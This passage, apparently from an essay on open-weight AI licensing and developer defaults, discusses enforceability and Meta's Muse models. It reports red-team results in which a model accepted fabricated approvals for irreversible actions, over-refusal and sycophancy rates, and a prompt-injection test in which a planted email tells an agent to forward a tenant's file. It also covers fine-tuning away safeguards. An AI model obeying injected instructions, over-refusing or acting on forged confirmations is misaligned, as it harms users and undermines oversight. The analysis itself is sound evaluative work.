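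In its card, Meta also rated Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, and estimated the same for cyberattacks and loss of control. It compared the model with Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on six tests of biological and chemical knowledge. Muse Glimmer scored lower on all six, by about 2 to 17 percentage points, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to create new threats. Meta doesn't give this as a reason for choosing Apache 2.0, but a developer might see little point in restricting a small model when anyone who wants to misuse it can download a stronger one.

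#### Muse Spark Open

Meta set more restrictive terms for its larger model, Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and was released on October 15, 2026, under a new license, the Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", implying that some can't. The terms reportedly include a revenue condition of $20 million for companies that host the model. This could affect platforms that offered the model on the day of release, including Baseten, Groq and Together AI, depending on how much they earn.

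Meta's announcement doesn't mention an acceptable use policy or list any forbidden uses. Neither does PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming library. This is weak evidence that the license has no use restrictions, because a license can include a whole policy through one sentence and a web address, as the Llama 4 license did, and a launch announcement might well leave that out. The two announcements show that Meta attached commercial conditions to Muse Spark Open, but they don't show whether it dropped the use restrictions.

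Both posts describe changes to the model itself. PyTorch explains that Meta gave the open version extra safety training so that it would resist misuse even without external filters. A use restriction, such as a rule against building weapons, depends on people obeying it. The extra training is meant to make the model refuse to help those who don't. Developers can also combine the two, and the Llama 4 policy forbade users to remove safety measures.

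#### Mistral, DeepSeek and NVIDIA

Mistral's terms also vary by model, with commercial conditions on Medium 3.5 and Large 4 but none on Small 4. DeepSeek kept the plain MIT license for V4-Pro.

NVIDIA had long used its own license, the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement, which let people modify and redistribute a model if they included a copy of the agreement and a notice crediting the company in set wording. It set further conditions for its Cosmos models. In 2026 NVIDIA moved to OpenMDW, a permissive license written for AI models. This was a smaller change than Meta's, since Chae and colleagues had already classed NVIDIA's own license as permissive. The main advantage for users may be that they no longer have to study one company's terms.

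The table includes Llama 4 for comparison.

| Release | License | Use restrictions | Commercial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Meta's own license | 22 rules | Separate permission for companies with over 700 million monthly users at release |
| Mistral Small 4 (2026) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | Modified MIT | None | No rights for companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue |
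| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | MIT | None | None |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None in the license; the card mentions a usage policy | None |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Model License | None mentioned in Meta's announcement | Yes; reportedly a $20 million revenue condition for hosts |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Adapted MIT | None reported | A condition for companies that sell hosting |
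| NVIDIA models released under OpenMDW (2026) | OpenMDW | None | None |

### Are commercial conditions replacing use restrictions?

That would require developers to drop use restrictions and adopt commercial conditions instead. Muse Spark Open is the best candidate, but the evidence is incomplete. Meta's Llama licenses always had a commercial condition, so with Muse Spark Open Meta at most dropped the use restrictions and changed that condition. With Muse Glimmer, it dropped both.

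The other companies' histories don't fit the claim well. DeepSeek dropped its eleven restrictions in January 2025 without adding any commercial condition. Alibaba dropped its limit on user numbers when it released the open Qwen3 models. Mistral did add commercial conditions in 2026, but its usage policy already excluded open models, so the conditions didn't replace anything. NVIDIA replaced a fairly permissive license with another permissive one.

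Two separate trends explain the table better. Several developers have stopped attaching use restrictions to new weights, and some of them, particularly Meta and Mistral, now reserve commercial conditions for their larger models and release smaller ones without them. But DeepSeek V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 are large models with permissive licenses, so the developer's business probably matters too. Meta and Mistral both sell access to models through their own services, and a cloud company that downloads the weights can compete with them by selling access to the same model. A condition on hosts limits that competition without affecting most other users.

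These eight rows cover only a few well-known developers and don't show how many people use each model. They are enough to show that the exchange isn't a general rule, but not to estimate what share of all new models have use restrictions.

Commercial conditions would be a poor substitute for rules about harm, because whether a host earns more than $20 million has no bearing on what its customers do with the model. DeepSeek's old ban on certain fully automated decisions might have given the neighbor with the leak some protection. V4-Pro's license contains no such rule, so if the association builds its repair queue on that model, any protection has to come from the law, the association or another company in the chain.

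The older restrictions will take a long time to disappear, because they still apply to the Llama models that people have already downloaded. Chae and colleagues want future licenses to include such restrictions too, and propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models. Their version would replace the copyright notice with a model card, add terms on training data, and attach an acceptable use policy as an exhibit. Seven months after their survey, Meta released Muse Glimmer under the standard Apache 2.0 license.

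## Can a developer hold anyone to these terms?

Under United States law, a developer can probably enforce these terms in only a few cases. To win a lawsuit over a banned use, a developer such as Meta would first need either a copyright in the weights or a contract with the person it is suing. For a contract, that person must have had notice of the terms and agreed to them. Federal copyright law and any other license that comes with the model must not override the restriction. Finally, the developer has to find the breach, prove it, and show a court what remedy would help.

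Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, go through these steps and expect most restrictions on open weights to fail at one of them. Much of this is prediction, and in 2026 Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects weights at all.

### Does copyright protect the weights?

Copyright would be the more powerful right, because it applies to everyone who copies a work, including people who never agreed to anything. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) shows how a licensor can use it. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project that let anyone copy its model-train software for free, provided that they kept the authors' notices and identified their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product without doing so. The trial court treated the requirements as promises, which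 would have left Jacobsen with a claim for breach of contract. The appeals court held that they were *conditions* of the permission to copy. Someone who ignores a condition is copying without permission, which is infringement, and the owner can ask a court to stop it.

A developer can sue for copyright infringement only if copyright protects the model's weights, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that it does. The U.S. Copyright Office requires a human author, and in 2023 it compared writing a prompt to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because developers choose the data and the methods but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are essentially a formula for turning inputs into outputs.

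One counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley respond that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. That difference may not settle the matter, because Northmere's staff made many deliberate choices about which answers to reward when they trained Tarn, and a court could find enough human creativity in those choices.

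The fallback arguments are weaker. A developer could claim copyright in its selection of training data, but it seldom owns the data, and much of the selection is automated. It could argue that the weights contain copies of its own writing, but authors suing AI companies make much the same argument about their own writing. The software that runs the model is probably protected, but users can run the weights with other software.

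Even if the copyright is valid, breaking a use policy might not infringe it. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), an appeals court held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term is linked to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Meta's requirement to include a notice with every copy of Llama is much like the one in *Jacobsen*. But a ban on the unlicensed practice of law is about what people do with the output, so a court might treat it as an ordinary promise, which would bind only those who made it.

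### Who agreed to what?

A contract requires agreement but not a copyright. Courts usually accept a click on "I agree" (*clickwrap*) as agreement, even though few people read the terms. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 AI tools they studied, and cite earlier research in which only 0.2% of internet users opened the linked terms. Courts are much more skeptical of *browsewrap*, terms that sit behind a link and supposedly bind anyone who uses the site.

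In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded a free program by clicking a button. An invitation to review the license appeared below the button, where they would have had to scroll to see it. When some of them sued over privacy, Netscape tried to send the case to arbitration under that license. The appeals court refused because a reasonable person could have downloaded the program without noticing any terms.

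In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), Kevin Nguyen had ordered two heavily discounted tablets, and the bookseller canceled the order. The bookseller linked to its terms of use, which required arbitration, on every page of its website, including near the checkout buttons. The court held that an easily visible link wasn't enough by itself to bind Nguyen, because the bookseller hadn't told him that placing an order meant accepting the terms or asked him to accept them.

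The users in *Specht* had not clicked to accept the disputed terms, so a footnote in Chae and colleagues is wrong to describe the case as a decision against clickwrap. The error matters because a click before the download is the best evidence of agreement an open-weight developer can get. Meta requires one for official Llama downloads, but Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly upload copies of models elsewhere with the license changed or missing.

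Suppose Northmere had released Tarn this way, under a license that includes its ban on the unlicensed practice of law and requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the license. The software firm fine-tunes Tarn and posts the result on a public page, but forgets to include the license. The host downloads the fine-tuned model and sells the housing association access to it.

| Step | What did the recipient agree to? | What claim might Northmere have? |
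|---|---|---|
| The software firm downloads Tarn from Northmere | Northmere's license and use policy, with a click | Breach of contract, if the firm breaks the terms |
| The firm posts its version without the license | Nothing new | Breach of contract against the firm, for leaving out the license |
| The host downloads the firm's version | Nothing with Northmere | Copyright infringement, if the weights are protected |
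| The association buys access from the host | The host's own terms | Probably none |

Northmere's contract is with the software firm, but the association is the organization that might use Tarn to give legal advice. A copyright in the weights would help Northmere against the host, which copied them, but less against the association, which only sends text to the host's servers and receives text back.

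If the firm had included the license, Northmere could argue that the host knew the terms and accepted them by using the model. That argument might work, because *Specht* and *Nguyen* both involved consumers, and a court may expect a cloud company to read a license file. But the association would still have no agreement with Northmere. The host could copy the ban into its own contract, as DeepSeek's old flow-down clause required, and then enforce it. Northmere generally couldn't enforce the ban unless that contract also gave it the right to.

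### Can an accepted restriction still fail?

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. This is called *preemption*, and it can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer with no copyright in its weights may therefore be unable to get similar control through a contract.

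Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract's terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a license that banned commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract between two parties isn't equivalent to a copyright. Another appeals court rejected that approach in 2022, in a case where Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its claim was an attempt to control copying. In 2024 a federal judge in California went further. He dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that collected and sold public posts, and warned that X was trying to create a private copyright system.

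Rules about harm should be easier to enforce here than most terms. Henderson and Lemley think bans on training a competing model are the most likely to fail, because they restrict copying and competition. Rules against impersonation or malicious code protect other interests, and the most specific of these may survive. The order is roughly reversed under copyright, where Meta's notice requirement would be easier to enforce than its rules about harm.

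Developers might also try other statutes against people who remove a model's safeguards, which Meta's policy forbids. The federal anti-hacking law penalizes entering parts of a computer system without permission. Someone who downloads the weights already has the whole model, so Henderson and Lemley consider it a stretch to call fine-tuning away its refusals "hacking". The Copyright Office has also said that bypassing such safeguards doesn't violate the ban on breaking digital locks.

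#### A usage policy beside Apache 2.0

A restriction can also fail because the developer has already given the recipient broader permission. Chae and colleagues point out that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work. It also lists every condition for redistribution, and following a separate usage policy isn't one of them. An approved open-source license can't exclude particular fields of use.

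Suppose Northmere releases Tarn under Apache 2.0 and posts a usage policy on its website. If copyright protects the weights, the license gives the software firm permission to use them without following the policy. If copyright doesn't protect them, the firm never needed permission. Either way, Northmere can hold the firm to the policy only if the firm separately promised to follow it, and the firm doesn't make that promise just by downloading the weights.

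The usage policies for Qwen and Muse Glimmer both have this weakness. Meta's card for Muse Glimmer at least gives users some notice by mentioning the policy, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

A developer could ask people to accept the policy with a click before they download the weights. It would then have a contract with those people, although they could argue that the Apache 2.0 license permits what the policy forbids. They could also pass the model on under that license alone, and the next recipient would never have seen the policy.

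### What have developers done about breaches?

Since Meta can't see how people use a downloaded model, it may not learn of a breach. Even if it could prove that an association had used a chatbot to practice law without a license, it would have trouble showing how much money the breach had cost it, because it offers the model for free.

Meta tried to control copies of its first Llama model. In March 2023 it began sending takedown notices about unofficial copies, including some on the code-sharing site GitHub. A takedown notice asks a website to remove material that allegedly infringes copyright, and no court has to decide first whether the copyright exists. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people contested the notices. Meta was using the notices to limit who could have a copy, not to stop harmful uses.

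As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms. The image generator Stable Diffusion would have been a good test case, since people had modified such models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which nearly all the licenses forbid. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered to make such images, but the claim was based on California's law on unfair business practices and did not depend on the license.

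That survey of lawsuits is more than a year and a half old, and it could not have captured enforcement outside court. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and such threats, like license terminations, can stay private.

They also suggest that developers might avoid court because a ruling that strictly enforced their own online terms could make it easier for websites to sue AI companies. Many of these companies trained their models on text from other people's websites, sometimes despite terms that forbade it.

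Companies that keep their weights private have a simpler remedy. They can cut off access to their models, which Meta can't do with Llama. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a bot for the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A much larger shutdown followed a US government order in June 2026 that restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

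### Llama and the Chinese military

On November 1, 2024, a Reuters investigation revealed a prominent apparent breach of Meta's policy. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper from that June by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

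Besides the ChatBIT paper, another by two researchers at a state aviation company with ties to the PLA described using Llama 2 in work on strategies for airborne electronic warfare. A third paper covered the use of Llama in policing within China.

Llama 2's terms banned military, warfare and espionage uses. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned how much the ChatBIT project could have achieved with only 100,000 dialogue records. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers had not said whether anyone had put it into service. The Reuters article mentions no lawsuit, takedown or license termination.

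A lawsuit would probably have achieved little. Pomfret and Pang don't report where the researchers got the weights. If the researchers clicked through Meta's download page, Meta could say that they had accepted the policy. If they used someone else's copy, Meta might have had no contract with them. The breach was easy to find only because the researchers published it. Even if Meta had won in an American court, it would have had to enforce the judgment against part of a foreign military and check that nobody had kept a copy of the weights.

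#### The exception for US national security

Three days later, on November 4, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that there were more than a dozen of these agencies and contractors. Meta's announcement, Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), named 14 companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for missions such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

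The Deccan Herald called this a shift in policy and an exception to Meta's ban on military use. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, mentioned neither the ban nor ChatBIT. He argued that a global standard for open models was likely to emerge, and that America and other democracies would benefit if it were American rather than Chinese. The announcement probably wasn't a response to the Reuters article, which had appeared three days earlier, because Meta would have needed more time to arrange partnerships with 14 companies.

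The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, observed that the American military got permission to use Llama at least five months after the PLA had a model based on it. The think tank described the PLA's model as deployed, which Reuters had not established. Still, the PLA's researchers had gone ahead without permission, while at least some American contractors seem to have wanted it. Clegg described several of the contractors' projects as already under way, so some may not have waited.

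Meta kept the ban on military use in its policy for Llama 4, released five months later. A contractor that wants to use Llama for a military project therefore needs Meta's permission, and someone reading only the ban wouldn't know that Meta had already given it to others.

### Do unenforceable terms still work?

Chae and colleagues think a use policy can rely on measures other than lawsuits. They suggest making people acknowledge safety information before they download a model, encouraging users to report violations, rewarding responsible developers with badges and better visibility, and having platforms remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These are mostly proposals, and Chae and colleagues leave the question of whether they reduce misuse to future research.

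Platforms and hosts have the most practical power. They can take down a page or close an account under their own terms, whether or not copyright protects the weights. Meta lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many other companies as hosts or distributors of Llama, and tells users that these companies may add their own terms. In Tarn's case, the host could cut off the housing association in an afternoon, but it could do the same if Tarn had an MIT license and no use policy. Northmere's policy makes a difference only if the host adopts it or acts on it. A host also has no control over copies people have already saved.

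Companies may also follow terms that no court would enforce. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may prefer to comply rather than fight an expensive lawsuit, even one they would probably win. They cite research showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't make them. Newman and Sawicki similarly note that terms can still deter people after lawmakers declare them void. Their evidence comes from consumer contracts and AI services, not licenses for weights, but a company's lawyers have similar reasons to be cautious with either.

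This kind of deterrence works best on people who were already inclined to be careful, and it can stop them from doing useful things. Henderson and Lemley give the example of safety researchers, who may need to remove a model's safeguards to study them. Llama 3.2's ban on doing so has no exception for good-faith research. A ban on the unlicensed practice of law could likewise keep the tenant with the broken boiler from getting an accurate answer, even if nobody was likely to enforce the ban.

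Reputation has a similar limit. A housing association or a listed company may worry about headlines saying it broke Meta's rules, but the PLA's researchers published their work under their own names. Public pressure also depends on people knowing which model a product uses. Meta's "Built with Llama" label helps, but Apache 2.0 doesn't require products to display one.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with license terms. It requires certain developers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content and to bind licensees by contract to keep the labeling function working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the function must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the Act then requires the licensee to stop using the system. That gives the revocation legal force even if the weights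 have no copyright, though someone still has to discover that the labels are gone.

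## How much of the model's behavior does the developer still decide?

The developer decides nearly all of the model's behavior until someone downstream changes it. Even if Northmere could never enforce any of its use restrictions, it has already trained Tarn to refuse some requests, write in a certain tone and send people with legal questions to an adviser. A deployer that changes nothing keeps those choices in its product.

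So open-weight developers only partly leave behavior to deployers. Deployers can change how a model behaves, but a housing association that can't afford to retrain it, or doesn't know there is anything to change, ends up with the behavior the developer chose.

A developer can't avoid deciding how its model behaves by training it less. The older Mistral models that the company didn't tune for safety still have to respond in some way when a user asks for dangerous instructions. They are more likely to answer because they weren't trained to refuse, though Mistral at least warned people about this default.

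### The behavior Meta trained into Muse Glimmer

Meta designed Muse Glimmer as an *agent*, a model that acts by operating other software. Because the Apache 2.0 license restricts almost no uses, Meta's influence over the model comes mostly from training. Suppose the housing association replaces Tarn with Muse Glimmer and lets it arrange repairs. The model can now read tenants' files, write to plumbers and change appointments.

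In the model card, Meta describes three kinds of safety training. It trained the model on selected examples of correct behavior, including how to handle permissions and when to use a tool. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, to penalize "policy violations" and reward helpful responses to legitimate requests. It also generated training data to teach the model to recognize sensitive information, share as little of it as possible, and work on the user's device where it can.

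Meta needed rules before it could penalize the model for breaking them. The model card names some of these rules in a list of what Meta tested. The last column of the table gives questions the association might have about each behavior.

| Behavior | Meta's description | What the association would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model refuses harmful requests and gives "calibrated responses to borderline prompts" | Is a question about withholding rent borderline? |
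| Irreversible actions | A policy on confirming them | Does canceling a plumber's visit count, and should the tenant or a clerk confirm it? |
| Private data | A policy on data minimization | May the model tell a plumber that the tenant has asthma? |
| Scaffold boundaries | A policy on respecting the limits of the scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools | May the model open the neighbor's file if nothing blocks it? |
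| Failed actions | The model works out what went wrong and tries again instead of stopping | How often will it write to a plumber who doesn't reply? |

Meta must have answered at least some of these questions, explicitly or through its choice of training examples. The association can override those answers in its system prompt, but only for the questions it thinks of.

### Are the policies public?

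Meta doesn't quote any of these policies in the card. It mentions a usage policy but gives only the word "link" in brackets instead of a web address. Even a working link might not help much, since usage policies rarely deal with the model's own behavior.

Meta refers readers to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* for its evaluation methods. That report covers Muse Spark, the larger model that Meta distilled to make Muse Glimmer. It may contain more of the rules, because Meta later said it had introduced the company's behavior specification. A deployer would still have to work out which of Muse Spark's rules also applied to Muse Glimmer.

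A short list of principles in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) comes closer to a published specification. Muse Spark 1.1 is a hosted model, available through Meta's own services. Meta wants it to:

- remain "overseeable and correctable by Meta";
- avoid helping anyone gain power that others can't check, and avoid stating as fact what it doesn't hold to be true;
- serve the parties it works for diligently, and take instructions only from them, not from text it comes across;
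- follow Meta's guidance for the particular product;
- be honest, keep to users' informed preferences, respect agreements and common goods, and care about everyone its actions affect.

The last principle would cover the neighbor whose leak ranked low, even though he never used the system. The Llama 4 policy requires deployers to disclose dangers only to end users, so on this point Meta expects more of its hosted model than it required of Llama's deployers. Other principles would be hard to apply to downloaded weights, because Meta can't correct a copy on someone else's computer and the deployer decides which parties the model works for.

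This list evidently summarizes something longer. Meta looked for conflicts between the individual clauses behind the principles and built about 1,400 test scenarios from those conflicts and from borderline cases. When it had an intended resolution for a scenario, it labeled the scenario with it. So Meta has decided, in some detail, what this model should do when two principles conflict. Those decisions would be more useful to a deployer than the list, because the hard cases in housing are also conflicts, such as when a tenant wants a quick answer and a landlord wants a cautious one.

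#### Does the model follow the principles?

Training doesn't guarantee the behavior a developer wants. Meta wrote 437 scenarios to test whether Muse Spark 1.1 would break its principles under pressure. Two other AI models each played the adversary three times per scenario, and Meta judged each scenario by the worst of the six conversations. It reports an overall violation rate of 19.47%. The rate was highest, at 32.43%, for faithfulness to users' preferences, a category that included taking irreversible actions once someone had "confirmed" them. In many of the worst cases, the model refused several times and then complied, often after accepting a fabricated approval.

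Meta was looking for any failure it could provoke, so these figures don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. They suggest that training a model to ask for confirmation is weak protection if the model will accept a forged confirmation. Meta's advice to have a person confirm Muse Glimmer's irreversible actions would be sensible even if the model always asked for confirmation.

### How do other models' defaults differ?

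Muse Glimmer's card compares it with open-weight models of similar size from Google and Alibaba on two of the safety tests. CI Memories concerns *contextual integrity*, the idea that the setting determines whether sharing information is appropriate. For example, it is fine to give a plumber a tenant's address but not details of her rent arrears. The violation score counts inappropriate sharing, while coverage measures how much of the information needed for a task the model shares. Siren AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email in which a fake plumber tells it to forward a tenant's file.

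| Model | CI Memories: violation (lower is better) | CI Memories: coverage | Siren AgentDojo: attack success (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 26.4 | 64.8 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.1 | 53.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 53.4 | 66.9 | 40.3 |

Gemma had less than half of Muse Glimmer's violation score, but it also shared less of what the task required. A deployer that keeps the default accepts the developer's balance between these two errors. Qwen shared almost the same amount of what the task required as Muse Glimmer, but its violation score was about twice as high, which this trade-off can't explain. Meta ran the comparison itself, but it had little reason to choose tests on which Gemma would beat its own model.

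A software firm might pick Qwen because it writes better code, and also get the way Qwen handles private data. The firm would not learn from a permissive license or a use policy that Qwen handles private data differently from other models.

#### Refusals and tone

Meta keeps a version of Muse Spark 1.1 that never had refusal training and uses it to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Refusals are something a developer adds, and developers add different amounts. In Meta's test of harmless tasks for agents, Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly refused 16.5%, compared with 5.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These are hosted models, but open-weight developers also have to decide what their models should refuse. If they make a model too strict, the tenant with the broken boiler may not get an answer to a lawful question.

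Tone involves similar trade-offs. Meta measured how often models wrongly agreed with users and how often they wrongly pushed back. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of undue agreement (32.4%) and the highest rate of undue pushback (23.4%). For Muse Spark 1.1, the rates were 49.2% and 13.9%. A model that readily disagrees would help a tenant who wrongly believes she may stop paying rent, but it might also contradict a tenant who is legally allowed to stop.

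Meta also had another model interview Muse Spark 1.1 about itself 84 times. Muse Spark identified itself as an AI every time, even when the interviewer invited it to describe itself as a person. The Llama 4 policy only forbids people from passing off the model's output as human, whereas training can make a model say that it is an AI, at least until somebody trains it differently.

#### What the other documents cover

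The other developers' documents contain little about such behavior. The Llama 4 policy protects safety measures but doesn't list them, and Mistral's warning about its older models mainly covers what Mistral left out of them. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of 500 models for safety-related words. Information security was the most common subject, appearing in 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological and nuclear dangers in 256 and bias in 183. The amount of safety language varied widely among DeepSeek's cards and among Mistral's, while most of Qwen's had little.

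These counts probably overstate how much a deployer can learn. For example, "capabilities" was one of the search terms for information security, and a card can include the word without describing any safeguard. A developer can also warn in a card that its model may be biased without explaining how it trained the model to handle questions people disagree about.

### Perplexity retrains DeepSeek R1

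A developer's defaults have been easiest to see in a model's answers to political questions. When users asked DeepSeek's R1 about topics that China censors, it often avoided the question or repeated the government's position. Chinese content rules are one likely source of that default. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained the model and released the new weights as R1 1776. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission because R1 was released under the MIT license.

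eWeek gives an example in which researchers asked both versions how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. R1 avoided a financial prediction and reinforced China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis, and warned that China might retaliate against American companies with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

eWeek reports that, to retrain R1, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 topics on which the model might give censored answers. The company then collected prompts likely to trigger such answers and trained the model to respond more openly. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, which the company used to check the result. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely the model was to evade each question or give an overly sanitized answer. Perplexity also tested whether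 the model had kept its skill at math and reasoning.

Perplexity named the default it disliked, explained why it wanted to change it, and described how it measured the change. This is much more than Meta offers for the policies behind Muse Glimmer. But Perplexity also promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", and its test can't support that. The test counts evasions, so a model that confidently took one side on Taiwan every time could do very well, whether or not its answers were correct or fair.

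Perplexity also had to decide what a good answer about Taiwan looks like, so R1 1776 replaces DeepSeek's default on disputed political questions with Perplexity's. A company that uses the model without further changes still leaves that choice to Perplexity.

R1's default was unusually easy to discover, since anyone could ask about Taiwan and see the model avoid the question. By contrast, if an agent tells plumbers too much about tenants, the association might not notice for months. To fix the problem by retraining, the association would also need its own experts, training data and tests, a heavy burden for an organization that only wanted a help page.

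### How well do defaults survive downstream changes?

Further training can remove the safeguards in open weights. Perplexity changed one default on purpose when it made R1 1776, but the tests it describes cover censored topics and reasoning, so they don't show what happens to behaviors the fine-tuner didn't consider. If the software firm trains Muse Glimmer on landlords' letters, the model might keep asking before it cancels an appointment, or it might stop because the letters contain few examples of an assistant asking permission. The firm would have to run the same test before and after training to find out.

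Chae and colleagues want this kind of testing to become routine. They propose a "safety card" on which the developer would record whether further training can bypass the model's safeguards and, if known, how little training it takes to weaken them. Fine-tuners would repeat at least the most important safety tests after any change, even a minor one, and update the card. They assume that safety properties don't automatically carry over to a modified model, which seems right given how much a fine-tuner can alter.

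Meta's published figures only partly show how much it still decides about its own models' behavior. Meta compressed Muse Glimmer's weights to fit the model on home computers, and it reports that average accuracy on 15 common benchmarks fell by 0.2% in one version and 1.0% in the smaller one. It doesn't separately report whether the compressed versions refuse or ask for confirmation as often as the original. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta reports "strong safeguards" after the extra safety training and invites developers to train the model further, but it doesn't include a measurement of how strong the safeguards are after developers do so.

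Some defaults can change without any training. Meta warns users that Muse Glimmer's reasoning, the work it does before answering, "cannot be switched off", because the chat template always starts it. Unsloth distributes a repackaged version of the model, *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, and offers "toggles for thinking" in its own software. If those toggles do stop the reasoning, Unsloth has overridden one of Meta's defaults without changing the weights. By contrast, the "I'm just an AI" disclaimers in Maczan's experiment came more from training than from the template, so editing the template could remove only part of the habit.

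#### How many deployers change anything?

Download counts can't show how much of a model's behavior the developer still decides. The page for the compressed version of Muse Glimmer recorded 136,783 downloads in a month, but a company may download a model many times, or download it once and serve thousands of customers. The count also doesn't distinguish deployers that retrain the model from those that run it unchanged or soon delete it.

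Repackaged copies are also hard to interpret. The Optime model that arpecious posted under Meta's card could be Muse Glimmer with a new name or a version that behaves quite differently, and the card would look the same either way. A useful survey would have to ask deployers what they changed and test their products against the original model to catch unintended changes. It would also have to treat system prompts separately from retraining, because an association that adds two sentences of instructions changes what tenants read but leaves nearly all of the developer's other choices in place.

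### Behavior inherited from other models

Even the developer may not know where a behavior came from. Developers often use an older model to help train a new one, for instance by having it write training examples or judge which of the new model's answers are better. The new model can then pick up the older one's behaviors without containing any of its weights.

Chae and colleagues find that model cards rarely disclose these influences in any standard way, and call the result a "hidden heritage" problem. A deployer can't tell whether a model's refusals, or the way it frames moral questions, came from its developer or from another company's model. They don't report how many of the 500 cards leave this out, so "rarely" is their judgment rather than a measured rate.

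Suppose Northmere had used a larger company's chatbot to write Tarn's practice answers about law. The chatbot ended every such answer by recommending an adviser, and Tarn learned to do the same. When the tenant asks the housing association why its assistant keeps sending her to an adviser she can't afford, the association can check its own prompt and find no explanation, and the software firm will find none in the landlords' letters. Northmere might truthfully say that it never wrote a rule about advisers. The association can describe the behavior but can't give a purpose for it, and there may never have been one.

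Hosts often can't answer questions about a model's behavior either. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a page for customers who try the model on the company's servers, states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model and refers them to the outside model card. A customer who wanted to know when the model asks for confirmation would find that the card names the policy but doesn't quote it.

The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would fill part of this gap. A developer would name each model that influenced the new one, how it did so (for example, through written examples or feedback on answers), and what it may have affected, such as reasoning, style or refusals. The card also has boxes for behavior in particular fields, including whether the model avoids giving specific legal advice without a disclaimer and refers users to professionals. With a completed card, the association could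 tell the tenant that the habit came from the chatbot, but it still wouldn't know why the chatbot's developer wanted it.

Naming the source model also doesn't show which behaviors came from it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's name identifies both R1 and Llama. If the model avoids a question about Taiwan, R1's examples are the likely cause, but a user would have to compare it with the original Llama to be sure. Meta likewise discloses that it distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, but not which of Muse Glimmer's behaviors came from the larger model and which came from its own safety training.

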